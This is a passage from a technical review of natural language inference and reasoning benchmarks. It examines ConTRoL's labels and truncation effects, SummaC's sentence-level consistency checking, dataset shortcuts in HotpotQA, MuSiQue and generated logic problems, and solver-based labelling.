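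The third row is more favourable to the old datasets, since BART scored 4.6 points higher on ConTRoL when it had trained on sentence pairs first. The test set has about 800 items, so the gap could be partly due to chance. If the gap is real, training on sentence pairs helped BART, but not necessarily by improving its reasoning. ConTRoL has only about 6,700 training items, so any earlier training in comparing a statement with a text would probably help.

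*Scaling Synthetic Logical Reasoning Datasets with Context-Sensitive Declarative Grammars* (2024) reports that extra training on computer-generated logic problems lowered accuracy on ConTRoL, and that the size of the drop depended on the problem set. ConTRoL's exam passages test careful reading as well as logic, and generated problems offer little practice in careful reading.

### Long premises and missing text

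On ConTRoL, BART's accuracy fell from about 65% on premises shorter than 500 words to 40% on those longer than 3,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that the dataset relies heavily on reasoning over passages.

A simpler explanation for part of the fall is that all the models except Longformer read at most 512 tokens, premise and hypothesis together. That is roughly 400 English words, so they saw about half of an average multi-paragraph premise and less than a seventh of a 3,000-word one. If the sentence that settles the question was in the part they didn't see, they could not have worked out the answer by reasoning.

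Truncation can't explain everything. A single paragraph of 148 words fits easily within the limit, yet BERT scored only 51.2% on the single-paragraph items, compared with 40.3% on the others. Longformer, a model designed for long texts, could read up to 3,000 tokens in this test. It beat RoBERTa, the model it was built from, by four points, but did no better than BERT-large, which could read only 512.

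The breakdown by type doesn't separate the two explanations either. BERT scored 74.6% on coreference and about 40% on both logical reasoning and information integration. Information integration items need facts from several paragraphs, so they tend to have long premises as well as hard questions. A cleaner experiment would cut each long premise down to the sentences the answer depends on. Accuracy should recover if the model had trouble finding those sentences or fitting the premise into its input, but stay low if it had trouble drawing the inference.

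### What the exam statements give away

Liu and colleagues also trained models on only one half of each pair:

| Model | Hypothesis only | Passage only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36.1% | 33.1% | 47.4% (base), 50.6% (large) |
| BART | 43.4% | 35.9% | 56.3% |
| Longformer | 44.2% | 38.6% | 49.9% |

They conclude that expert-designed questions have kept the dataset free of significant annotation bias. I find that hard to reconcile with the Longformer row. Giving Longformer the passage raised its accuracy by less than six points, so it could get most of its advantage over guessing from the hypothesis alone. Their explanation is that Longformer "sees more context", but that can't apply when its only input is a hypothesis averaging 12 words.

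BART trained on a million sentence pairs scored 45.0% when given the passage, and BART trained on ConTRoL's hypotheses alone scored 43.4%. Each score has a standard error of nearly two points, so the transfer score is indistinguishable from the hypothesis-only score.

ConTRoL's cues still look weaker than those in SNLI or MultiNLI, but the hypothesis-only models for those datasets were trained on hundreds of thousands of examples. ConTRoL has far fewer training items, so its hypothesis-only score of 44% could be an underestimate, as the first such score on Adversarial NLI was.

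The data split may also have helped the fine-tuned models. Liu and colleagues describe a random split and, unlike SNLI's designers, don't mention keeping the hypotheses for one passage together. If they assigned each passage-hypothesis pair separately, nearly every test passage also appeared in training with other hypotheses, which would make these models look slightly better than they were. This would not affect the 45.0% result, since that model never trained on ConTRoL.

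### Language models on the same exams

Three years later, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023) tested two prompted models and one fine-tuned model on both ConTRoL and MultiNLI in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4*. This comes closer to testing whether models' ranking on sentence pairs predicts their ranking on passages.

| Model | MultiNLI | ConTRoL |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on each dataset | 90.0% | 48.8% |
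| GPT-4 | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| ChatGPT | 55.4% | 58.5% |

RoBERTa is far ahead on sentence pairs but last on passages. The paper lists the same 48.76% for RoBERTa on another exam dataset, so there may be a copying error, but the 45.9% reported in 2020 would also put it last. The two-point gap between ChatGPT and GPT-4 on ConTRoL could be due to chance.

Much of the reversal comes from training data. RoBERTa had nearly 60 times as many training pairs for MultiNLI as for ConTRoL, while the other two models had one solved example in the prompt. The paper also reports that GPT-4 did not reliably answer with one of the three labels, which must have lowered its scores on both tests. So the table shows that a model can score 90% on MultiNLI mostly because it was trained on that dataset, but not that RoBERTa reasons worse than ChatGPT.

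Later models did much better. Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023) collected twelve reasoning datasets in *GLoRE*, and in a 2025 update they added models trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. One of these, DeepSeek R1, scored 78.4% on ConTRoL without fine-tuning on it. *GLoRE* reports using only the logical-reasoning part of ConTRoL, but it lists 805 items, the size of the whole test set.

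Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, tested seven such models on a different set of exam questions. On the 3,402 questions in the entailment format, accuracy ranged from 75.2% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to 83.8% for R1. Both sets of questions come from public practice material, so the models may have been trained on some of them. Even so, by early 2025 the gap between the best models and educated people on such passages had shrunk from 26 points to about nine, and current models are much stronger than R1.

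That history doesn't make sentence-pair scores a good proxy for skill on passages. The 2020 models failed on passages despite excellent sentence-pair scores, and nobody needed R1's SNLI score to see that it succeeded on them.

### Checking a summary one sentence at a time

Researchers have also used NLI models to check computer-generated summaries of long texts for added or distorted facts. The model takes the document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and the checker flags any summary that the document doesn't entail. Early attempts worked poorly. In one, an NLI model was only slightly better than guessing at telling consistent summaries from inconsistent ones (52%), and in another, choosing summaries by their NLI scores increased the number of errors.

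*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributed the models' poor results to a mismatch in length, because they had been trained on single sentences but were being given whole news articles. In one example, the document doesn't support the last of the summary's three sentences, yet a model given the whole document and summary at once assigned a 91% probability that the summary was entailed.

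Their remedy was to split both texts into sentences and run the NLI model on every combination. For the same example, this produces a grid of entailment probabilities:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
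| Highest in the column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The highest number in each column shows how well the best document sentence supports that summary sentence. The simpler version of SummaC averages these three numbers to get 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the average would be 0.985. A second version, SummaC-Conv, uses every number in the column, not only the highest. It counts how many probabilities fall into each of 50 equal ranges, and a small trained layer turns the counts into a score.

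Laban and colleagues tested both on six collections of summaries that people had checked. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries, because in some collections over 90% of the summaries have the same label. Guessing scores 50%. A RoBERTa model that read whole documents scored 61.3%, the simple version of SummaC 72.1% and SummaC-Conv 74.4%. The best earlier method, which generates questions and compares the answers found in the two texts, scored 69.4%.

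Skill learned on sentence pairs carried over to documents once the researchers had turned the documents into sentence pairs. Better NLI models also tended to make better checkers. With the simple method, an old model trained on SNLI scored 56.9%, a BERT-sized model trained on SNLI scored 66.6%, and one trained on MultiNLI scored 69.5%.

A further experiment complicates the explanation about length. The researchers varied how they split the texts for two large models. One was trained only on MultiNLI, and the other was also trained on VitaminC, a set of claims paired with evidence from edited Wikipedia articles.

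| What the model compares | MultiNLI | MultiNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document, whole summary | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole document, one summary sentence | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| One document sentence, one summary sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| The same, with SummaC-Conv's trained layer | 73.0% | 74.4% |

Splitting the texts greatly improved the first model's results. With the simple method, it made no difference to the second model, which already scored 72.1% on whole documents. VitaminC's evidence is also short, so the second model did not do better simply because it had trained on longer premises. The difficulty with long texts seems to have come largely from what models learn from MultiNLI, and training on different short pairs mostly removed it.

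SummaC's method also shows how little multi-step reasoning the job requires. It compares each summary sentence with one document sentence at a time, so it can't combine two facts. It works as well as it does because most summary sentences restate something from a single place in the document. But suppose a document reports in one place that a firm closed its Lyon plant in March, and in another that the Lyon plant was its last in France. A summary may correctly state that the firm closed its last French plant in March. Neither document sentence entails this alone, so every number in the column should be low, and SummaC would mark the summary as doubtful. Laban and colleagues mention this problem. Using blocks of two neighbouring sentences raised SummaC-Conv's scores by up to half a point, but that would help only when the two facts are next to each other.

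### Evidence about something else

A summary and its document concern the same events, but a system that checks claims against an encyclopedia may retrieve a page about something else. A model trained on SNLI's labels may still treat the claim and the page as describing the same event.

Chen, Malaviya and colleagues measured this in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) with a benchmark they call RefNLI. They took claims from VitaminC and from FEVER, another fact-checking dataset, searched Wikipedia for related passages, and had a RoBERTa model compare each claim with each retrieved sentence. RoBERTa frequently reported contradictions when the sentence came from a page about the wrong subject. For example, it answered "contradiction" when the claim was that Wales has a large region rich in coal and the retrieved sentence described deposits of rare-earth elements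 in some unnamed place.

For the benchmark, they sampled 1,143 pairs in which RoBERTa had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" although the sentence came from the wrong page, and labelled them by hand. Only 103 were real entailments or contradictions, and 905 were neutral. The other 135 were ambiguous, such as a claim about when the director Sabbir Khan made his first film, paired with a sentence about when "he" made his first film.

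The researchers then trained another model, T5-large, on different datasets and tested it on the unambiguous pairs. They also gave the test to Google's language model Gemini 1.0 Ultra, along with eight solved examples.

| Model and training data | Neutral pairs labelled neutral | "Contradiction" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| T5, SNLI | 22.0% | 8.4% |
| T5, MultiNLI | 42.2% | 10.9% |
| T5, Adversarial NLI | 67.0% | 19.0% |
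| T5, five datasets together | 53.9% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, prompted | 90.5% | 36.8% |

SNLI produced the worst results in the table. Among the datasets with their own row, Adversarial NLI did best on neutral pairs. Chen and colleagues think it enforces the assumption least, though the datasets also differ in many other ways.

These percentages are not error rates for ordinary fact-checking, because every pair is one for which a similar model had already given a definite answer, usually a wrong one. Real contradictions are also so rare in the set that even a careful model would raise many false alarms. The abstract makes language models look worse than the results do, reporting that both fine-tuned and prompted models fail, with more than 80% false contradictions. That is true of T5, but Gemini recognized nine in ten neutral pairs. However, Gemini found only 59% of the real contradictions,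 compared with 92% for T5 trained on all five datasets.

To test whether the training data was the problem, Chen and colleagues removed entailment and contradiction pairs in which the shared words made up 15% or less of all the distinct words in the two sentences. They reasoned that only the same-event assumption could have justified those labels for sentences with so little overlap. After the removal, T5 labelled 69.1% of the neutral pairs correctly, up from 53.9%.

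The improvement fits their account, but the filter may also have created a new lexical cue. It removed no neutral pairs, so any pair with very little overlap in the filtered data is neutral. T5 could have learned that rule instead of learning to recognize whether two texts are about the same thing, and the rule would work well on sentences from unrelated pages.

They also suggest that unclear reference explains some of the disagreement among human annotators. They judged the reference ambiguous in nearly half of the pairs they sampled from ChaosNLI (500 from SNLI and 500 from MultiNLI). Annotators chose "neutral" more often for those pairs, as we'd expect if some of them didn't assume a shared event. Their other evidence, a correlation between the vote counts for each pair of labels, is weaker. They treat −1 as perfect agreement, but with three equally common labels the correlation would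 be −0.5 even if every annotator agreed on every item.

### How checkers work in 2026

Some recent work still uses the older kind of model with short inputs. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) extracts individual facts from a text, rewrites each as a plain sentence, and pairs it with the sentence it came from. A DeBERTa model trained on MultiNLI then judges each pair, and the researchers compare its answers with those of people and a language model. As in SummaC, the NLI model is given the right evidence and doesn't have to find it.

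*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) takes another approach, training a language model by rewarding it for consistent reasoning steps, with the model itself judging the consistency from an NLI prompt. To show that a model can do this, the paper tests two versions of Qwen3 4B on SNLI and on MathNLI, a set of mathematical entailment pairs. The instruction-tuned version scored 90.8% on SNLI and 92.2% on MathNLI. The base version scored 54.5% on SNLI but 83.3% on MathNLI, so its SNLI score was a poor guide to how well it judged mathematical statements, which are closer to its intended task.

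*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that grade other systems' answers, uses an NLI model to identify which verdict a written explanation supports. On explanations written by people, the model recovered the writer's actual verdict 81% to 88% of the time in six languages but 56% of the time in Yoruba, so the researchers left Yoruba out. People recovered the verdict 99% of the time on a control sample of 75 human explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu, so most of the model's errors were probably not caused by unclear explanations.

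## What makes a question require several steps

A question about a short premise can take more steps of reasoning than a question about a long one, so it helps to distinguish length, support and proof depth. Length is the number of words or sentences in the premise. Support is the smallest set of sentences from which the answer follows. Proof depth is the number of successive inference steps in the shortest derivation of the answer.

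One of ConTRoL's exam passages describes a bank robbery in eleven sentences. The hypothesis is that Tuisdale's other bank gave the customers emergency access to cash. The opening sentence calls the robbed bank "the only bank in Tuisdale", so the hypothesis is false. Liu and colleagues present the item as a test of combining information from a whole passage, but it can be answered from that one sentence in one step.

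Three short sentences can require many more steps: "The first box holds one coin. Every later box holds twice as many coins as the box before it. There are ten boxes." The last box therefore holds 512 coins, but a reader who goes from box to box has to double nine times, using the previous result each time.

Support also differs from depth. If three sentences state that Ann is tall, Ben is old and Carl is rich, a hypothesis that repeats all three facts needs every sentence but no intermediate conclusion, because the reader can check each fact separately.

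A story can contain many relevant events without the reader having to track them to answer a question. In the generated dataset Boxes, each story describes objects being put into seven boxes, taken out or moved, and the question is what a certain box contains. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) found that in the basic version, the last sentence to mention an object always shows where it is, however long the story. In a harder version, where the contents of a box can move without being named, that rule is right 82% of the time after one operation and 54% after five or more.

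### Ten television shows

ConTRoL's television example is short but needs a real derivation. Ten new shows appeared in September: five sitcoms, three hour-long dramas and two news magazines. By January only seven were still on the air, and five of those were sitcoms. All five sitcoms therefore survived, along with two other shows, which leaves three possibilities:

| The other two survivors | Dramas cancelled | "At least one cancelled show was a drama" | "No drama remains" |
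|---|---|---|---|
| Two dramas | 1 | True | False |
| One drama and one news magazine | 2 | True | False |
| Two news magazines | 3 | True | True |

The hypothesis that at least one cancelled show was a drama is true in every row, so the passage entails it, which matches the gold label. The hypothesis that no drama remains is true in one row and false in two, so it is neutral by the strict definition, but Liu and colleagues label it a contradiction.

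A looser standard could explain that label. There are ten ways to pick two survivors from the three dramas and two news magazines, and only one leaves no drama. If all ten were equally likely, the hypothesis would be false nine times in ten, so a reader who judged by likelihood might reject it. But the original exam offered "cannot say" as an answer, which is correct here.

### Three athletes

Liu and colleagues also print a puzzle about three athletes to show how hard ConTRoL's logic can be. It has four sentences:

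1. Each athlete won a first, a second and a third prize, in different events.
2. Either Anne or Josie came second in tennis.
3. Anne's prize for the javelin was the same as Josie's for swimming.
4. Tanya came first in swimming, and her prize for the javelin was the same as Josie's for tennis and Anne's for swimming.

The hypothesis is that Josie was best with the javelin. The paper gives no worked solution, so the enumeration below is not Liu and colleagues' own. It assumes that no two athletes shared a prize in the same event. Since Tanya won the swimming, Anne came either second or third in it, and the other clues then fix everything else:

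| Event | If Anne came second in swimming | If Anne came third in swimming |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming | Tanya, Anne, Josie | Tanya, Josie, Anne |
| Javelin | Josie, Tanya, Anne | Josie, Anne, Tanya |
| Tennis | Anne, Josie, Tanya | Anne, Tanya, Josie |

(Each cell lists first, second and third place.)

The right-hand column contradicts the clue about tennis, because Tanya comes second there. That leaves the left-hand column, where Josie wins the javelin, so the passage entails the hypothesis.

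Liu and colleagues write that Josie "is actually not the best with the javelin", which would make the hypothesis a contradiction. If that is the gold label, a system that solves the puzzle correctly would be marked wrong. The claim would be wrong even if prizes could be shared. Josie would then not win in some solutions, but the solution above would still be valid, so the correct label would be neutral.

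Two doubtful examples are weak evidence of ConTRoL's overall error rate, but the researchers picked both to illustrate the dataset. Both require a derivation, and checking such an item takes the same work as solving it, so a mistake is easy to miss.

### Deleting a sentence

Josie wins the javelin in both columns of the table, so the clue about tennis makes no difference to this hypothesis. Nor does the clue that links Anne's javelin prize to Josie's swimming prize. A shorter derivation uses only the opening sentence and the last one:

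1. Tanya won the swimming, so neither Anne nor Josie did.
2. Josie's prize for tennis was the same as Anne's for swimming, so Josie did not win the tennis either.
3. Josie won one first prize, so it was for the javelin.

This suggests we can test whether a question needs each sentence it seems to need by deleting that sentence and checking whether the correct answer changes. In the puzzle, deleting either or both of the middle sentences doesn't change the answer. Deleting the last sentence leaves four possible arrangements, and Josie wins the javelin in only one of them, so the hypothesis becomes neutral.

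In the television example, the sentence about ten new shows is redundant because the next sentence gives the number of each kind. Deleting any one of the other three sentences makes the hypothesis about a cancelled drama neutral. The support for this hypothesis is therefore three of the four sentences, compared with two of four in the athlete example.

The same edits can then test a model. If deleting a sentence changes the correct answer but not the model's, the model's original answer did not depend on that sentence as it should have. If the model's answer changes when the correct one does not, irrelevant text affected the model.

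The deletion test has limits. If a passage gives the decisive fact twice, deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, so the tester has to delete combinations. Neutral items need a different test because, under strict logic, removing information can never make a conclusion follow. For those, the tester can add the missing fact and see whether the model's answer changes. A question can also need every sentence without needing several successive steps, as the sentences about Ann, Ben and Carl show.

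### Depth depends on the rules

We have to decide what a step is before we can count steps. In the coin example, a reader who knows about powers of two can calculate the last box's contents without working through the boxes in between.

Juran and colleagues give a case from elementary logic. The premises are *a*, "if *a* then *b*", "if *b* then *c*", and so on up to "if *e* then *f*", and the goal is *f*. If the only permitted step is to infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B", the proof takes five successive steps. If a reasoner may also infer "if A then C" from "if A then B" and "if B then C", there are 42 different proofs, and no single step belongs to all of them. Each proof still uses every premise and takes five steps in total, but some steps can happen side by side, so the longest run of successive steps can fall from five to three.

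A program that generates logic problems usually picks a proof of, say, five steps, writes out its premises, adds irrelevant ones, and records the problem's depth as five. Juran and colleagues call this planting a proof. It guarantees that five steps are enough, but a shorter proof may exist, so they count mandatory steps, the ones that every possible proof contains under a stated set of rules.

The results differ greatly between datasets. ProofWriter's depth-5 problems have 4.74 mandatory steps on average, so nearly all of their stated depth is required. In FLD×2, a generated collection meant for training, depth-5 problems average only 2.08 mandatory steps, and 40% of problems across all depths have none. These FLD×2 figures exclude problems that the audit's rules can't derive, about a third of those at depth 5. ProverQA supplies a chain of reasoning with each problem. In 54% of its hard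 problems, compared with 8% of its easy ones, the conclusion follows from a smaller set of premises than the chain cites, so the chains overstate the work required most often in the hard problems.

A problem can be hard even if it has no mandatory steps. If its only two proofs each take ten steps and share no steps, the solver can avoid any particular step but still has to take ten. The length of the shortest proof is therefore a better guide to how much work a problem takes than its mandatory steps, which are a good guide to what the solver has to do.

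### Two paragraphs, one needed

The best-known evidence that apparent steps can be unnecessary comes from HotpotQA, a 2018 question-answering dataset. Crowd workers wrote its questions to require combining information from two Wikipedia paragraphs, which is known as multi-hop reasoning. Each question comes with those two paragraphs mixed with eight irrelevant ones, called distractors.

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) discusses a question that asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese reserve protects. A reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that the bonobo used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question is about an animal, so a reader can find a former name there without knowing what the reserve protects.

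To see how often this works, they built a BERT model that reads each paragraph separately and answers from the one it scores as most promising, so it can't combine information from two paragraphs. Its F1 score, which here measures word overlap between its answer and the correct one, was 67.08, while the best published systems at the time scored just under 70. When they cut each question to five words, starting from "who", "what" or a similar word, the score fell only to 52.13.

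People could do it too. On 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared person or thing, graduate students scored 87.37 when they saw all ten paragraphs. A different group scored 82.06 without seeing one of the two supposedly necessary paragraphs. Some of them may have already known an answer, but that would also be a shortcut.

The researchers then examined 100 of these linking questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo question. Another 26 gave more description than a reader needed to identify the answer. Eight had all the necessary information in one sentence, and the remaining four had faulty or ambiguous answers.

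Choosing better distractors seems to solve only part of the problem. Min and colleagues replaced the old ones with paragraphs that misled their model, and its score fell from 67.08 to 46.84. After they retrained it on questions with distractors chosen the same way, its score rose to 60.10. Whether a question needs two steps therefore depends on the surrounding text as well as on its wording, and distractors that mislead one model may not work on another.

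### Building questions that need every step

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue* to prevent these shortcuts. They joined simple questions from existing datasets where the answer to one appeared in another. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

They kept a pair only if a trained model did badly on both of its questions under certain conditions. The model saw the opening question without its paragraph, to make sure that memory wasn't enough to answer it. It saw the follow-up question with the linking answer blanked out ("Who succeeded ___?"), and had to do badly even when given ten paragraphs that included the right one. Only 26.5% of the follow-up questions remained. The researchers then chained the pairs into questions of two to four steps, had crowd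 workers phrase them naturally, and added distractor paragraphs from the same pool to bring the total to 20. They also made sure that no simple question or its answer appeared in both the training and the test data.

The F1 scores below compare the result with HotpotQA and with 2WikiMultihopQA, another multi-hop dataset:

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
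| Model that answers from one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |

Both precautions mattered. The one-paragraph model scored 59.2 without the check on linked questions, and 85.1 with an ordinary random split between training and test data.

A score of 32.0 is still high for a model that never sees all the evidence, given that the best model with access to all of it scored 49.8. The best model broke each question into simple ones and answered them in order. Its score fell from 57.9 on two-step questions to 28.1 on four-step ones, as we'd expect if each step can introduce an error. An ordinary model that read the whole text at once scored about 42 regardless of the number of steps, which suggests that it often skipped some of them.

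A stricter version of the dataset builds in a deletion test by pairing each question with a copy whose paragraphs lack the answer to one of the simple questions. A model gets credit only if it correctly identifies which copy has enough information. A shortcut that ignores the missing paragraph fails because it gives the same response to both copies. The one-paragraph model's test score dropped from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best full model's dropped from 52.3 to 34.8.

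MuSiQue's guarantee that a question requires several steps depends on the model used to filter its questions. A later model that has memorized more of Wikipedia may easily answer a question with the link blanked out, even if a 2021 model couldn't.

### Statistical shortcuts in generated logic

A model can't solve generated logic problems by recalling facts, since "if Alice is smart and cautious, then Alice is sad" isn't a fact about the world. The problems still contain cues to the correct labels, even though a program computes those labels and no crowd workers introduce their own habits of phrasing.

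In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on problems of this type. Each problem lists some adjectives that are true of Alice and some "if … then" rules, and asks whether another adjective must be true of her. They first proved BERT capable of the task by setting its parameters by hand so that each layer carries out one round of inferences. This version solved every problem up to a depth of ten.

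They then generated problems in two ways, 560,000 with each method, and trained an ordinary BERT model on each kind. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and works out the answer. The "answers first" method decides at random which adjectives are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem of the type, so a model that had learned the correct procedure would do equally well on both. The table gives accuracy by proof depth, where guessing would get 50%:

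| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Training on both kinds together didn't fix this. The mixed model scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new problems of those kinds, but 55.2% on problems made with a slightly changed version of the "answers first" method.

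This is partly because simple counts, such as the number of rules, predict the answer. Adding a rule can make more conclusions provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "true". The answer is "true" for 92.7% of "rules first" problems with 80 rules. This cue follows from how logical consequence works, not from writers' habits.

When Zhang and colleagues balanced the training data so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer in most problems, accuracy on "answers first" problems at depth 6 rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. This confirms that BERT had used the number of rules to predict answers, and that this caused only some of its errors.

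Removing several such cues at once soon becomes impractical. Suppose that a share *p* of the problems with a certain feature have the answer "true". To get equal numbers of both answers without losing any problems with that feature, the researchers must generate at least this many times as many problems as they want to keep:

*k* = 0.5 / (1 − *p*)

Among problems with 15 facts, *p* is about 0.91, so *k* is about 5.5. If the average rule length is also fixed, *p* rises to 0.975 and *k* to 20. If the number of rules is fixed as well, *p* rises to 0.991 and *k* to about 56.

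Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT "has not learned to reason". This conclusion is fair if reasoning means following the correct procedure on any problem of the type. But the "rules first" model still answered 96% of "answers first" problems correctly at depth 3, so it had learned something that carried over to short proofs. Above all, the experiment gives reason to doubt that a high test score shows a general skill when the test problems come from the same generator as the training problems.

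### Whether later models escape the shortcuts

A follow-up with the same generators has partly solved the training problem. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) uses a deletion test to create training data by making near-copies of problems, but with the opposite answer, for instance by removing a rule that the proof needed and adding a harmless one. This reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02.

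Even with this data and two other improvements, their eight-layer networks scored about 95% on "rules first" problems at depth 6 and 62% on "answers first" ones, similar to BERT's scores. On problems no deeper than those in training, networks with many more layers, up to 128, did about as well answering directly as writing out their steps, but writing out the steps still worked better on deeper problems.

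Large language models usually write out their steps, and they don't need to be trained on a particular generator. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) gave several of them a puzzle in which each person likes some dishes and dislikes others. The model must choose which dishes to order so that at least one of each person's preferences is met, or report that no choice works. These puzzles are easiest with few or very many people per dish, and hardest at about 4.3.

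GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on the easy puzzles but fell to about 10% on the hard ones. DeepSeek R1, which Hazra and colleagues observed trying options and backtracking, did better on the hard puzzles than the other models did on the easy ones. It was also almost perfect on a simpler type of problem similar to Zhang and colleagues' rules about Alice. Hazra and colleagues attribute the other models' failures to the lack of statistical shortcuts in hard puzzles. But hard puzzles also require more searching, so low scores on them don't prove that the models used shortcuts on the easy ones.

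Juran and colleagues have newer results on problems they built so that every planned step is mandatory. The table shows accuracy on the problems whose answer is entailment or contradiction:

| Model | 1–3 steps | 4–7 steps | 8–12 steps | 13 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |

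All the models got at least 97% of the neutral problems right, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash didn't succeed by avoiding the answer "neutral". It had no training set from which to learn this generator's statistics, so the explanation for BERT's high scores doesn't apply. A current model can carry out long derivations, at least on short templated problems. When gpt-oss-120b failed, it answered "neutral", and in every error the researchers traced by hand, the premise it reported as missing was in the text.

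Models that train on such data can still use shortcuts. In ProofWriter's test problems, 96% of the contradictions and 7% of the entailments have a negated hypothesis, so a rule that looks only for the negation tells the two apart 94.5% of the time. A similar cue nearly misled Juran and colleagues. Small models seemed to learn more from problems with many mandatory steps than from equally long problems with few, but the deeper proofs more often ended in a negated contradiction. The advantage disappeared once the researchers balanced the negations. The small models they trained on mixtures of these problems also failed the deletion test: they still answered "entailment" after the researchers removed a premise that every proof needed.

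## Correct labels and checked steps

Most NLI labels come from votes, a practice Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) call "entailment by democracy" in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. Exam answer keys are more authoritative, but ConTRoL's doubtful labels suggest that such keys can be wrong too.

One safeguard is to translate each item into logical formulas and compute the label with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true in the same situation. The formulas are satisfiable if they can and unsatisfiable if they can't.

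### How a solver works out a label

Here is a premise of three sentences, translated into first-order logic. The symbol ∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Everyone who paid has a key. | ∀x (Paid(x) → Key(x)) |
| Nobody with a key is waiting outside. | ∀x (Key(x) → ¬Outside(x)) |
| Omar paid. | Paid(omar) |

For a hypothesis *h*, the solver tests whether the premises *P* can be true together with not-*h*, and then whether they can be true together with *h*. The two results determine the label:

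| Can *P* and not-*h* be true together? | Can *P* and *h* be true together? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Entailment |
| Yes | No | Contradiction |
| Yes | Yes | Neutral |
| No | No | The premises are inconsistent |

Suppose the hypothesis is "Omar is waiting outside". Omar paid, so he has a key, which means he is not outside. The pair is a contradiction because *P* and *h* can't both be true, but *P* and not-*h* can. "Omar has a key" is an entailment. "Lena is waiting outside" is neutral because the premises don't mention Lena, so she could be inside or outside.

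If we add a fourth premise, "Omar is waiting outside", no situation makes all four premises true, so both tests fail for every hypothesis. A program that ran only the first test would label every hypothesis an entailment, including "Lena is on the moon". *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) therefore checks that the premises are consistent before accepting any entailment.

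No program can settle every question in first-order logic, so a solver sometimes stops without an answer. Such failures seem to be rare on benchmark items. Ansari and Liza gave the solver Z3 five seconds per test, and it always reached an answer.

The same tests cover other kinds of question. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the question types in AR-LSAT, a dataset of analytical reasoning questions from the US Law School Admission Test (LSAT), as solver tests. An option "must be true" if its negation is incompatible with the premises, while an option that "could be true" only has to be compatible with them.

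The label also depends on how a dataset treats missing information. Under the open-world assumption, a statement that the premises neither prove nor refute is neutral. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the premises don't prove counts as false, so "Lena is waiting outside" would be false and no item could be neutral.

### Generated rules

The easiest way to get formulas for a text is to write the formulas first. A program picks facts and rules, derives the answer, and turns the formulas into English with templates. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) built RuleTaker this way in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. Their models reached 99% accuracy, and over 95% on questions that needed longer chains of inference than those in training. According to *Breaking the Language Barrier* (2023), RuleTaker has five sets with closed-world labels, whose questions need at most 0,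 1, 2, 3 or 5 levels of inference. At depth 0, the text states the answer.

*ProofWriter* (2020) added proofs. Its system derives one new conclusion at a time, adding each to the text, until it has a full proof. The ProofWriter data also include an open-world version of RuleTaker. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) used this version and compared its semantics with separate implementations for two types of solver. The comparison is sensible because an error in a generator can affect every label it produces.

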